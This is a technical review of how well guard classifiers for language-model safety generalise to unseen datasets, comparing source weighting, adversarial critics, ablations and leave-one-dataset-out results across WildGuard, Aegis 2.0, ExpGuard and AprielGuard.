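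The encoder *f*<sub>z</sub> turns a text into numbers, and the critic *f*<sub>d</sub> turns those numbers into one score. *L*<sub>c</sub> is the ordinary classification loss. *L*<sub>d</sub> is the difference between the critic's average scores for public and production text. The critic tries to make *L*<sub>d</sub> large and the encoder tries to make it small. (The team set λ to 0.01 and kept the critic's parameters within narrow bounds, since it could otherwise inflate the difference just by scaling up its scores.)

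Markov and colleagues compared three training sets. The first had about 90,000 public examples, the next added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the largest also had 60,000 labelled production examples. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve on production text, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores about the share of harmful items. In each cell, the score without the critic comes before the score with it:

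| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With labelled production data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 → 0.491 | 0.551 → 0.476 | 0.843 → 0.818 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.621 → 0.632 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 → 0.453 | 0.093 → 0.507 | 0.443 → 0.533 |
| Average of all eight categories | 0.385 → 0.532 | 0.458 → 0.533 | 0.713 → 0.728 |

The critic helped a great deal when the team had no labelled production text, but very little when it did. Adding the labelled production examples raised the average from 0.458 to 0.713, and the critic alone achieved only about 30% of that improvement.

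Markov and colleagues also warn that academic data may hurt once a team has enough labelled examples of its own. They may be right, but the comparison can't confirm it, because none of the three training sets contains only production data.

This looks much better than Fomin's +0.4, probably mainly because OpenAI's critic had 100,000 unlabelled production texts, so the encoder could learn to bring public text and the actual target closer together. Under LODO, the critic has only the training sources, and making those look alike doesn't necessarily make a new source look like them. In Fomin's runs, accuracy rose by about 13 points on BIPIA but fell by 9 on Mosscap, and he found no setting that raised overall accuracy and stayed stable across random seeds. A team that already has unlabelled text from its own users is closer to OpenAI's position and has more reason to try this.

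Projecting out source directions means deleting 16 activation directions, as described earlier, which removed information about attacks as well as sources. Deleting random directions lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points on average.

Fomin got the small gain by zeroing features from a sparse autoencoder, a model that converts the activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. He considered a feature suspect if its weight in the classifier fell by half or more when he held out one of the datasets. On Gemma-3-27B, 22 of the 50 most heavily weighted features met that test, and he set them to zero.

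The 0.7-point gain is probably a little too high, because the labels of the held-out dataset influenced which features he removed. He found the suspect features by comparing each classifier with one trained on every dataset, including the held-out one. Switching to sparse features changed LODO accuracy more than any of the seven interventions did. It raised accuracy from 68.3% to 76.2% on Gemma but lowered it from 81.8% to 74.5% on Llama-3.1-8B.

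### Patterns that no source contains

Weights can only change how much the classifier learns from examples it has. In a logistic regression on word counts, the slope of the loss with respect to the coefficient β<sub>f</sub> of word *f* is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta_f} = \sum_i \frac{w_i}{n_i} \sum_j (p_{ij} - y_{ij})\, x_{ijf}$$

where *p*<sub>ij</sub> is the predicted probability of harm, *y*<sub>ij</sub> is the label (1 for harmful) and *x*<sub>ijf</sub> is how often the word appears. If the word never appears in the pool, every *x*<sub>ijf</sub> is zero, and so is the slope, whatever the weights. Training then leaves the coefficient where it started.

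Using a language model's activations can partly help a classifier handle words missing from all its sources, because an unfamiliar word can produce activations similar to those of a familiar one. But changing the source weights can't create that similarity. *Physical AI* makes the same point about robots, where weights control how often a robot sees each kind of demonstration but can't supply behaviours that no demonstration contains.

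Including a pattern at all can matter far more than its weight. AdvBench and HarmBench each make up about half a percent or less of Fomin's pool. His classifier caught 71.1% of their prompts when he held the datasets out one at a time, but only 44.6% when he held out both. Training on a few hundred similar prompts, at their natural weight, therefore raised the catch rate by 26 points. Rao and colleagues saw a similarly large effect from WildGuardTrain's real user prompts, which are only 2.2% of its items.

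Changing the weights can't remove the correlation between source and label either. A source whose examples all have the same label still has only that label at ten times the weight. Only new text, such as harmless prompts in the style of HarmBench, can change this.

Markov and colleagues fixed a similar fault that way in an early version of their system, which rated the phrase "black women" as hateful. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. The pairs taught the model that neither an insult nor the name of a group is enough to make a text hateful. When they added the 69,000 curated synthetic examples, the system's score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551. A much larger batch of synthetic text with unchecked labels made the system worse.

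### Why fine-tuned guard models may respond differently

Fomin's linear classifiers can't fit every training example, so the source weights determine which mistakes they make. Fine-tuning changes how the model represents text, so giving a source more weight might lead the model to learn a useful feature that a linear classifier could never create. But a model with billions of parameters can fit nearly all of its training data, and once the loss on every source is close to zero, changing the weights has almost no effect.

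Sagawa and colleagues ran into this with Group DRO. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them to predict the label without comparing the sentences. The team grouped the examples by correct label and by whether such a word was present. They also trained image models to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA) and to tell waterbirds from landbirds (Waterbirds).

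The table gives test accuracy on the worst group. In each cell, ordinary training comes before Group DRO:

| Dataset | Trained until it fits the data | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 65.7% → 66.4% | 66.0% → 77.7% |
| CelebA | 41.1% → 41.1% | 25.0% → 88.3% |
| Waterbirds | 60.0% → 76.9% | 6.7% → 86.0% |

Group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets until the team stopped training early. With early stopping, it raised the worst group's accuracy on MultiNLI by nearly 12 points, while average accuracy fell by only 1.4. Teams usually fine-tune language models for a few passes through the data (Markov and colleagues made at most three), so weighting could well have a larger effect on guard models than it had on Fomin's classifiers.

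These results don't predict success on a new source, because every group in the test data was also in the training data. The groups also included counterexamples to the shortcut, such as contradictions without "never". A pool of one-class sources has no such counterexamples for Group DRO to emphasise.

### Choosing examples or merging models instead

Two unrelated projects called UniGuard take other routes. The one from October 2026 selects examples, and the one from April 2025 combines trained models.

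*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) started with WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. A language model scored each example from 1 to 5 for difficulty and for clarity, meaning whether the text contains enough information to judge it. The team then sampled across the range of scores and kept 1,000 cases, in effect giving most examples a weight of zero. Because the sampling follows the scores and not the sources, each source's weight is its resulting share of the 1,000.

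The team then used a language model to rewrite the cases as conversations and as logs of AI agents using tools, producing 8,482 training samples. The team fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard model (0.6 billion parameters) on these samples, and its average F1 on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies rose from 23.6 to 68.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same samples, without the team's two extra training objectives, raised it to 55.7.

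Most of the gain therefore came with the new formats, which fits the argument about missing patterns. On ordinary prompts and responses, the average F1 fell by 0.35 points. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the model handles new kinds of harm. Their ablations don't compare the 1,000 selected cases with 1,000 random ones, so the value of selecting by clarity and difficulty is still unknown.

The 2025 UniGuard puts the weights on models. O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, trained some classifiers on one policy each and others on many policies. In the simplest case, merging averages their parameters:

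$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_j w_j\, \theta_j$$

An automated search tried up to 50 sets of weights for each policy and kept the one with the best F1 on validation data. Each attempt takes little compute because it requires only a test of the merged model, not another training run. With synthetic training data, the average F1 on seven public test sets was 81.99 for the single-policy classifiers, 90.48 for the multi-policy classifier and 90.76 for the merged model, so nearly all of the improvement came before the merging.

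The OpenAI moderation set has no training portion, so it is the closest thing here to a held-out source. Merging raised F1 on it from 87.15 to 87.16 with synthetic training data, and from 87.44 to 87.73 with real data. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that merging single-task models does worse than training one model on all the tasks together, and that the merged models must share an architecture and a starting point. Merging may be a convenient way to adjust a finished classifier, but there is little evidence that it helps with unfamiliar text.

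### A procedure for choosing weights

*DataFlex* defines the best mixture as the set of weights that gives the lowest validation loss after training. The choice of validation data therefore decides the outcome. If it comes from the sources in the pool, the search will reward weights that improve the in-pool score. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes up the easier case in which the developer has a clean sample of the target text and can tune the weights to suit it. A team preparing for unknown sources has no such sample, so it has to use some of its own sources as stand-ins:

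1. Before seeing any results, choose a few rules to compare, such as natural proportions, square-root weighting and equal weighting. Cap any source that would otherwise make up most of the pool.
2. Run the two-level test described earlier, with inner held-out sources for choosing the rule and an outer one for the final score. Recalculate the weights each time a source leaves the pool.
3. Compare the rules by their plain average over the inner sources, so that a large source doesn't decide the matter. Keep natural proportions (with the cap) unless another rule wins by more than the scores vary between random seeds.
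4. Repeat with each source as the outer one. Report every source's score under the chosen rule and under natural proportions, as well as the averages.

With three rules and 17 sources, the formula for two-level testing gives 425 training runs. That is manageable for logistic regressions that train in minutes. For a fine-tuned guard model, a team could reduce the number to 51 by grouping the sources into six families.

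The separate scores matter because a small average change can hide large changes on individual datasets. Projecting out the source directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a set of attacks delivered through software tools. A company that filters email might want that trade-off, but one that runs tool-using agents would not.

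## Measuring what each source adds

A team that has built a pool may want to know whether each source is worth keeping. The usual method is a remove-one ablation, which means taking out one source, retraining, and testing the new classifier on the same benchmarks as before. If *S* is the full pool and *T* is a benchmark, the effect of source *D*<sub>i</sub> is

$$\Delta_i(T) = s(S,\, T) - s(S \setminus \{D_i\},\, T)$$

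A positive number means that the source helped on *T*.

LODO can use the same training runs but needs different tests. It tests each classifier on the source missing from its training data, so the test changes from run to run, while an ablation keeps the tests fixed. The grid below has invented scores for three sources and one outside benchmark, X:

| Source removed | Test on A | Test on B | Test on C | Test on X |
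|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| A | **0.75** | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.92 | **0.81** | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.90 | **0.80** | 0.78 |

Subtracting each LODO score (in bold) from the top score in its column gives the remaining gaps of 0.17, 0.09 and 0.14. An ablation on X uses the last column, where adding A raises the score by 0.08, adding B lowers it by 0.01 and adding C makes no difference. Leaving C out of training therefore makes the classifier much worse on C but doesn't change its score on X.

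After running LODO, a team can fill in the rest of the grid with more testing and no more training, unless the pool contains related sources. LODO removes related sources together, while an ablation usually removes only one. If two sources are near-duplicates, removing either one alone changes little, so both look useless. AdvBench and HarmBench partly substituted for each other in this way in Fomin's pool. Before deleting several sources that seem to add nothing, a team should therefore test removing them together.

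### WildGuard's four parts

Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard four times, each time without one part of WildGuardTrain. These are the F1 scores (%) on prompts:

| Part removed | Share of pool | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation set | AegisSafetyTest | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildGuardTest, vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70.8 | 72.1 | 89.4 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 85.5 | 91.7 |
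| Adversarial synthetic | 47% | 71.1 | 75.3 | 90.9 | 99.0 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 90.7 |
| Vanilla synthetic | 36–40% | 75.3 | 73.5 | 90.6 | 99.5 | 79.3 | 85.7 | 93.4 |
| Real user prompts | 2.2% | 60.5 | 69.8 | 90.2 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| Annotator-written | 11% | 71.5 | 71.1 | 79.4 | 96.4 | 99.4 | 84.8 | 88.5 |

(The share for vanilla data is a range because the paper doesn't say whether the complex-response items left the pool with it.)

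Removing the real user prompts from WildGuardTrain lowers F1 by 10.3 points on ToxicChat and 2.3 on the OpenAI set, and changes the other scores by about a point at most. ToxicChat's prompts also come from real users of a chatbot. The large drop there is surprising, because OpenAI's moderation API labeled the real prompts in WildGuardTrain, and that API does badly on ToxicChat. The prompts may have helped mainly by showing the classifier how ordinary people write. About 87% of ToxicChat is harmless, so a classifier trained on few real chats could have flagged too many harmless prompts. Separate figures for precision and recall would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only F1.

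Removing the adversarial synthetic data from training lowers F1 on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts from 85.5 to 77.1, but lowers F1 on its vanilla prompts by only one point. The same method produced the adversarial prompts in both the training data and the test.

Removing the annotator-written prompts lowers the score on AegisSafetyTest by ten points. About a third of those prompts come from AegisSafetyTrain, so the drop probably reflects, in part, the loss of training data that resembles the test. It is weak evidence about how much the prompts help on unrelated tests.

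The annotator-written part contains no responses, yet removing it lowers response classification scores the most. Average F1 on four public response tests falls from 82.4 to 76.4, including a drop from 94.7 to 81.8 on XSTest. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, a related set, use the same prompts, which derive largely from HH-RLHF, so a shared origin with the removed part may explain the falls on those two tests, but not the one on XSTest.

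Rao and colleagues also trained a classifier on response harm alone. It averaged 76.4 as well, and on each of the four tests it scored within about a point of the classifier trained without annotator-written prompts. A response-only classifier presumably can't learn from items that have no response. Learning to judge prompts may therefore help a classifier judge responses, although two training runs are weak evidence.

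### Is every source essential?

Rao and colleagues' results support the claim that each part of the pool matters a great deal for at least one test, which is weaker than their own claim that each part "is essential for high performance across tasks". In 20 comparisons on the five public prompt sets, removing a part from the full pool raised the score ten times, lowered it nine times and left it unchanged once. Removing the vanilla synthetic data raised F1 by 4.5 points on ToxicChat and from 88.9 to 89.8 on all WildGuardTest prompts.

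The averages in the paper's main table obscure much of each source's effect. Removing the vanilla data lowers the average on the public prompt sets from 86.1 to 83.6, but HarmBench accounts for the whole drop, and the average of the other four sets rises by 1.8 points.

All 239 HarmBench prompts are harmful, so every flag is correct, and a classifier that catches a share *r* of them has an F1 of 2*r*/(1+*r*). An F1 of 98.9 therefore means it caught about 98% of the prompts, and 79.3 means about 66%. The prompts missed at 79.3 may be largely requests for copyrighted text. HarmBench has a category for those, and the vanilla part supplies 1,507 of the 1,771 synthetic training items about copyright. SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 handwritten dangerous requests, has no harmless prompts either, so two of the five public prompt sets can't measure false alarms.

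(The main table also contains an apparent error. It gives a public prompt average of 84.8 without the annotator-written data, but the five separate scores average 83.6. The loss is 2.5 points, not the 1.3 that the text reports.)

The paper gives one score for each version and doesn't mention repeated runs, so small changes are hard to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues trained each of their Aegis 2.0 classifiers three times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was usually a point or less, but reached 2.1 points in one case. If WildGuard's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. The 0.9-point rise on WildGuardTest could then easily be due to chance, and so could the rise in XSTest refusal F1 from 92.8 to 94.9 without the annotator-written prompts. A ten-point fall is almost certainly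 not due to chance.

The full-pool score used as the baseline may also have been high by chance. Rao and colleagues trained six base models on the full pool, and the models' averages on the public response tests ranged from 78.8 to 82.4. Mistral-7B, which they used for the ablation, scored highest. Removing the adversarial data lowered its average to 78.6, about what the weakest base model scored with the full pool, so that drop is weak evidence that the adversarial data helps. Removing the annotator-written prompts lowered the average to 76.4, which is still clearly below all six full-pool scores.

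Pool size is another problem. Removing the adversarial data takes away nearly half of the items, and also nearly half of the training steps if training still made two passes through the data. The paper describes no control for this, such as a classifier trained on an equally small random sample of the whole pool.

The number of items removed can't explain the ToxicChat results, though. Removing 1,888 real prompts lowered F1 there by 10.3 points, while removing more than 31,000 vanilla items raised it.

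### Specialist data in ExpGuard

In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar ablation on a guard model for finance, medicine and law. Harmful requests in these fields can look innocent to a non-specialist, as in their example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request is for help in misleading people about that risk.

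The team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts around them. It added real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and human-written prompts from Aegis 2.0 and HH-RLHF. The finished training set has 56,653 items. The table gives F1 (%) on public benchmarks and on the team's own specialist test:

| Part removed | Items removed | Public prompts | Own prompts | Public responses | Own responses |
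|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.7 | 93.3 | 78.5 | 92.7 |
| Specialist | 19,907 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| Real user prompts | 8,859 | 84.1 | 93.2 | 77.9 | 92.3 |
| Human-written | 27,887 | 81.3 | 93.4 | 73.9 | 92.3 |

The specialist data adds eight points on the team's own prompts and almost nothing on the public ones. Since the same procedure generated the specialist training and test prompts, the eight points are roughly the gap left by training only on the other sources. Without the specialist data, the model scores 85.3, barely above WildGuard's 84.4 on the same prompts.

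On specialist responses, removing the specialist data lowers the score by only 0.7 points. The full model leads WildGuard by 15.3 points there, so nearly all of that lead must have another cause. One plausible cause is the choice of response models. In the training data, Mistral-7B wrote the compliant answers and Gemma-3-27B wrote the refusals, for both general and specialist prompts. If the test responses come from the same two models, a classifier that has learned to tell Mistral's style from Gemma's has a large advantage, even on terms it has never seen.

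Removing the real user prompts barely affects the specialist test but lowers the public prompt average by 1.6 points. If ToxicChat, one of the six public prompt sets, accounted for the whole drop, its score would have fallen by 9.6 points, close to the 10.3 in WildGuard's ablation. The ablation table has only averages, so attributing the drop to ToxicChat remains a guess.

The human-written data matters most on the public tests and not at all on specialist prompts. It makes up half of the training set, so some of the loss from removing it may come from having less data. But removing the specialist part, about a third of the set, lowered scores on the same tests by only 0.6 points, so size probably isn't the main reason. A more serious concern is that three of the five public response tests (the test portion of Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF) are related to the human-written source. It's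 fair for Choi and colleagues to describe this source as the key to good results on public benchmarks, but it's less clear whether it would help as much on unrelated tests.

### Adding sources to Aegis 2.0

Researchers can also measure a source's effect by adding it to an existing pool. Ghosh and colleagues did this with topic-following data, a collection of 1,080 dialogues in which a chatbot has a narrow task, such as helping a user book an eye exam. Some user turns are off-topic, and the model has to decide whether to engage. The off-topic turns aren't dangerous, but the decision resembles moderation because the model applies a written rule to a user's message.

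Judging what the dialogues added depends on the choice of baseline. Ghosh and colleagues compare the new classifier with one whose instructions simply list the names of the harm categories. For the topic-following run, however, they seem to have used instructions that describe each category, because these looked more like the task instructions in the dialogues. The table includes both baselines, with mean F1 over three seeds:

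| Training data and instructions | OpenAI prompts | WildGuardTest prompts | WildGuardTest responses | XSTest responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, categories listed | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| Aegis 2.0, categories described | 0.786 | 0.843 | 0.759 | 0.860 | 0.812 |
| Aegis 2.0 and topic-following | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 |

Compared with the first baseline, the dialogues raise F1 by 4.0 points on the OpenAI set and lower it by 2.1 points on XSTest. Compared with the second, which is probably the fairer baseline, they raise F1 by only 2.4 points on the OpenAI set, and lower it by 2.7 points on WildGuardTest prompts instead of on XSTest. The average rises by less than a point in both comparisons.

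The benefit was clearer on four categories that the team defined only at test time. F1 rose from 0.722 to 0.748 for financial advice, from 0.875 to 0.890 for legal advice, from 0.895 to 0.941 for medical advice and from 0.699 to 0.772 for requests for explicit images. These gains would make sense if the dialogues taught the model to read and apply a rule. But the comparison classifier was apparently trained with a list of category names, while the new categories came with full descriptions, so familiarity with the format may account for some of the gain.

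The format of the instructions also affected how much the 5,200 synthetic refusals in Aegis 2.0 helped. Adding them raised average F1 by 2.6 points with a short list of category names, 1.9 with descriptions and 0.5 with the full list. With the full list, XSTest response F1 rose from 0.847 to 0.883, but both WildGuardTest scores fell by more than a point. Because the gain varied this much with the instructions, an ablation result may not hold for a team that trains its classifier differently.

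### New text or more training

When a team removes a source, the classifier loses both the text and some training steps. *GuardNet* is one of the few projects whose history helps to separate the two. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, built a detector of attacks on language models from three small neural networks, and they also describe the versions that led up to it:

| Versions | What changed | Change in F1 |
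|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | New sources | 0.46 to 0.87 |
| 1 to 2 | Same data, stronger penalties against overfitting | +0.048 |
| 4 to 5 | Sources with restrictive licences removed | about −0.16 |
| 5 to 6 | Same data, more passes through it | +0.023 |

Extra training on the reduced pool, which repeated the remaining examples, recovered only about a seventh of the performance lost when the licence audit removed sources. This result doesn't show whether the removed sources helped because of their variety or just because they added more distinct examples.

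The scores are unreliable. Most of these versions have only what Neves and colleagues call proxy scores, and the team doesn't say clearly which test each one comes from. A language model wrote all 50 items in the main development test, which the team also used to choose thresholds. When the team added four more sources of attacks to version 3, F1 on that test fell from 0.872 to 0.739. The drop could be partly chance, but it doesn't fit well with their conclusion that more varied attacks make a detector more robust.

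### A source helps most on tests that resemble it

Most of the large effects above fit this rule. Training on real user prompts helps on ToxicChat, training on disguised prompts helps on other disguised prompts, and training on prompts full of financial jargon helps on similar prompts. A source can resemble a test set in topic, style, labels or the method that produced it, so checking where the source and the test set came from will often predict where removing the source will reduce performance.

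A source can also help on tests that don't resemble it. Removing WildGuard's adversarial data lowered the classifier's score by 12.2 points on HarmBench's plainly worded prompts, a larger drop than on disguised ones. The annotator-written prompts helped with XSTest responses even though they included no responses. A team can therefore use resemblance to guess where a source will help, but not to rule out benefits elsewhere.

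An ablation's result also depends heavily on which benchmarks the team includes. If Rao and colleagues had left out ToxicChat, removing the real user prompts would have lowered the average over the other four public prompt sets by only 0.2 points. A team seeing that figure could reasonably have deleted its only text from real users. A source about suicide would also look unnecessary if no benchmark covered suicide.

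The team should therefore choose tests from the classifier's intended use before running the ablation. For a chatbot company, that means labelled prompts from its own users, with enough harmless ones to measure false alarms. The team should look at each test separately and repeat any close comparison with several seeds. If the users write like the people in ToxicChat, and removing a source lowers the ToxicChat score by ten points, that is a good reason to keep the source, even if removing it raises the scores on half of the other benchmarks.

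## Testing whether the failure moves to the source left out

To tell whether pooling has reduced cross-dataset failure or only moved it, a team needs both the pooling gain and the remaining gap for every source. LODO measures the remaining gap, which was large in Fomin's main experiment, and remove-one ablations show which sources a benchmark score depends on. Neither method measures the pooling gain, because neither compares the pool with a single source.

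### Separating variety from volume

For each left-out source *D*, the team trains a classifier on the pool without *D*, which can be called *P*, and one on each single source in *P*. It then trains another on *P*<sub>m</sub>, a random sample of *P* with only as many examples as the best single source, *A*. The pooling gain splits into two parts:

$$s(P, D) - s(A, D) = \underbrace{s(P_m, D) - s(A, D)}_{\text{variety}} + \underbrace{s(P, D) - s(P_m, D)}_{\text{volume}}$$

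In the invented example from the start, training on B alone gave 0.74 on C and training on A and B together gave 0.80. If a sample of the combined data, cut to the size of B, scores 0.79, nearly all of the gain comes from mixing the sources. If the sample scores 0.75, most of the gain comes from having more examples, and collecting more of B might have worked just as well.

The sample should contain the same share of harmful items as the single source, because otherwise the class balance changes along with the variety. A small sample can also give a good result by chance, so the team should draw several.

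A team cannot train a baseline classifier on a source with only one label, such as one that contains only harmful examples. Only six of the 17 sources in Fomin's collection contain both labels. To use the other 11 as baselines, a team would have to add the same set of examples with the missing label to each.

Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, ran this control on photographs of the eye. They trained five kinds of neural network to recognise glaucoma, using two of three public datasets and testing on the third, with three random seeds. The AUCs on the left-out dataset are averages over all of these:

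| Training data | AUC on the left-out dataset |
|---|---|
| Better single source | 0.743 |
| Mean of the two single sources | 0.702 |
| Both sources, cut to the size of the smaller one | 0.712 |
| Both sources in full | 0.695 |

The pooling gain is −0.048, with −0.031 from variety and −0.017 from volume. The volume figure is within the variation between seeds, so it isn't evidence that the extra images did harm. The full pool beat the worse single source by 0.034, which matters to someone who can't tell in advance which source is better. But networks tested on their own training dataset averaged 0.913, so most of the failure remained after pooling.

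Results from pooling two sets of photographs are weak evidence about pooling text from fifty datasets. The design would be easy to apply to text, though, and none of the guard-model studies discussed here has used it in full.

### Two pools tested on each other

WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 each mix several sources, and each has its own test set, so a cheaper and rougher check is possible. Ghosh and colleagues compared WildGuard with AegisGuard, the classifier they trained on Aegis 2.0. These are the F1 scores on prompts, with Meta's Llama Guard 3 for comparison:

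| Classifier | WildGuardTest | Aegis 2.0 test set | OpenAI moderation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.889 | 0.819 | 0.721 |
| AegisGuard | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.770 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.788 |

WildGuard and AegisGuard each lead on their own test sets, by 0.068 and 0.049 respectively. If pooling had removed cross-dataset failure, a classifier would gain little from training on data like the test set.

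WildGuard is built on Mistral-7B and AegisGuard on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If one base model is better by the same amount on both tests, that amount raises its classifier's lead and lowers the other's, so it cancels in the average of the two leads. The average home advantage is then about 0.06.

Shared prompts probably reduce AegisGuard's lead over WildGuard on the Aegis 2.0 test set. Both training pools contain prompts from HH-RLHF, and the test set presumably does too, so WildGuard has trained on prompts similar to some of those in the test. AegisGuard has no such advantage on WildGuardTest, because Rao and colleagues built it entirely from their synthetic prompts. That could be one reason why AegisGuard is further behind on WildGuardTest than WildGuard is on the Aegis test.

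The labels also follow different rules. In Aegis 2.0, a harmless question is labeled harmful if the model's answer made the conversation unsafe. WildGuard can't learn that rule from its own pool, and some of its errors on the Aegis test probably come from this difference in labeling.

Ghosh and colleagues chose their jury of language models partly for its agreement with WildGuard. The jury labelled only responses, so it could have affected the response comparison but not the prompt comparison. On responses, the classifiers score almost the same on WildGuardTest (0.754 for WildGuard and 0.757 for AegisGuard), and AegisGuard leads by 0.866 to 0.835 on the Aegis test. The average home advantage falls to 0.014.

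The home advantage is about four times as large for prompts, where the two teams applied separate rules, as for responses, where the rules were closer. This suggests that much of the difference on prompts comes from what each team counts as harmful, and less from unfamiliar text, but it doesn't prove it, because judging prompts and judging responses differ in other ways too.

Llama Guard 3 is a fairer baseline for judging what the Aegis pool added, because Meta started from the same base model as AegisGuard and trained it on unreleased data. On two datasets from outside its pool, AegisGuard beats Llama Guard 3 by 0.053 (WildGuardTest) and trails it by 0.018 (the OpenAI set), so the Aegis pool transferred better than Meta's data to only one of them.

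None of these comparisons measures the gain from pooling, because nobody trained AegisGuard on just one of the four Aegis prompt collections. They also don't measure the remaining gap exactly, which would require a third classifier trained on both pools, starting from one of these base models.

### Weak datasets behind good averages

WildGuard's results on public prompt sets in 2024 already had this pattern. Its average F1 of 86.1 was the best of the systems Rao and colleagues tested, but it scored lower than Llama Guard 2 on the OpenAI moderation set (72.1 vs. 76.1) and lower than a classifier trained on the first version of Aegis on ToxicChat (70.8 vs. 73.0).

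Those deficits of 4.0 and 2.2 points are small, and without repeated runs, the one on ToxicChat could be due to chance. The low scores themselves are also weak evidence, because F1 depends on the share of harmful items in a dataset. How far a classifier falls behind the best one on the same dataset is more informative.

*AprielGuard* (2025) contains a larger and more recent comparison, which makes this possible. The paper describes an eight-billion-parameter guard model from the software company ServiceNow, trained on about 328,000 samples. It tests the model against guard models from Meta, IBM, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The F1 scores below are for versions that give a verdict without writing out reasoning first, and the last row is the best score by any model in the full comparison:

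| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis 1.0 | Aegis 2.0 | BeaverTails | XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), loose | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B), strict | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
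| AprielGuard (8B) | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Best score | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The full comparison covers 14 models and settings on eight datasets that contain both harmful and harmless items. Each trails the best score by at least eight points on at least one dataset. Most fall furthest behind on ToxicChat.

Qwen3Guard is the clearest example of a weakness moving from one dataset to another. In loose mode, it has the best scores on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set but falls 16 points behind on Aegis 1.0. In strict mode, it has the best score on Aegis 1.0 but falls 18 points behind on ToxicChat. Both modes use the same trained model, so the weakness moved without any change to the pooled training data.

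AprielGuard's own scores come closest to a held-out test. Its data section describes the training set as entirely synthetic, which would make all the public datasets new to the model, but its abstract mentions a mix of open and synthetic data, so this is uncertain. AprielGuard is never more than eight points behind the best score on these eight datasets, while every other model in the comparison falls further behind on at least one. This is some evidence in favour of broad training sets.

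AprielGuard has the highest overall F1 across ten datasets of jailbreaks and prompt injections, at 0.93. But on one of them, safeguard, it scores 0.73, while a small Granite Guardian model scores 0.93.

That dataset was the easy one in Fomin's experiment, where a classifier not trained on it labeled 96.7% of its prompts correctly. With 30% of the prompts malicious, this accuracy corresponds to an F1 of about 0.94. The two studies use different samples of the dataset, but sampling alone can't explain such a large difference. Whether a left-out source is hard to classify must depend a great deal on the training data.

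The comparison in *AprielGuard* has no single-source baselines, and several of the competing models were trained on unreleased data. It shows which datasets classifiers do poorly on, but not whether those datasets were in any classifier's training pool. Mo and colleagues' test, described earlier, avoids that problem because they chose the training sources themselves.

### Leaving out the relatives too

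A left-out source may do well only because a similar source stayed in the pool. Fomin tested this by holding out whole categories at once, again with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Category held out | Datasets | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | AdvBench, HarmBench | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | WildJailbreak, yanismiraoui | 70.8% | 69.8% |
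| Indirect prompt injections | BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | Five datasets | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The drop in the first row, mentioned earlier, came from removing AdvBench and HarmBench together. Fomin attributes it to the two datasets' similarity in the model's activations, which averages 0.625 between them and 0.550 with the other datasets. Much of the classifier's success on a "new" dataset of harmful requests therefore came from having trained on a similar one.

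The next two rows cover jailbreaks and indirect injections, and the jailbreak row isn't good evidence of transfer between categories. Fomin describes two of his mixed datasets, jayavibhav and qualifire, as also containing jailbreaks, and they apparently stayed in the pool when he removed the jailbreak category. The classifier was still trained on plenty of jailbreaks, so a one-point drop is to be expected.

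The same applies to the harmless prompts, since the mixed datasets supply harmless text too. Even so, the classifier wrongly flagged 9.5% of harmless prompts, up from 5.8%.

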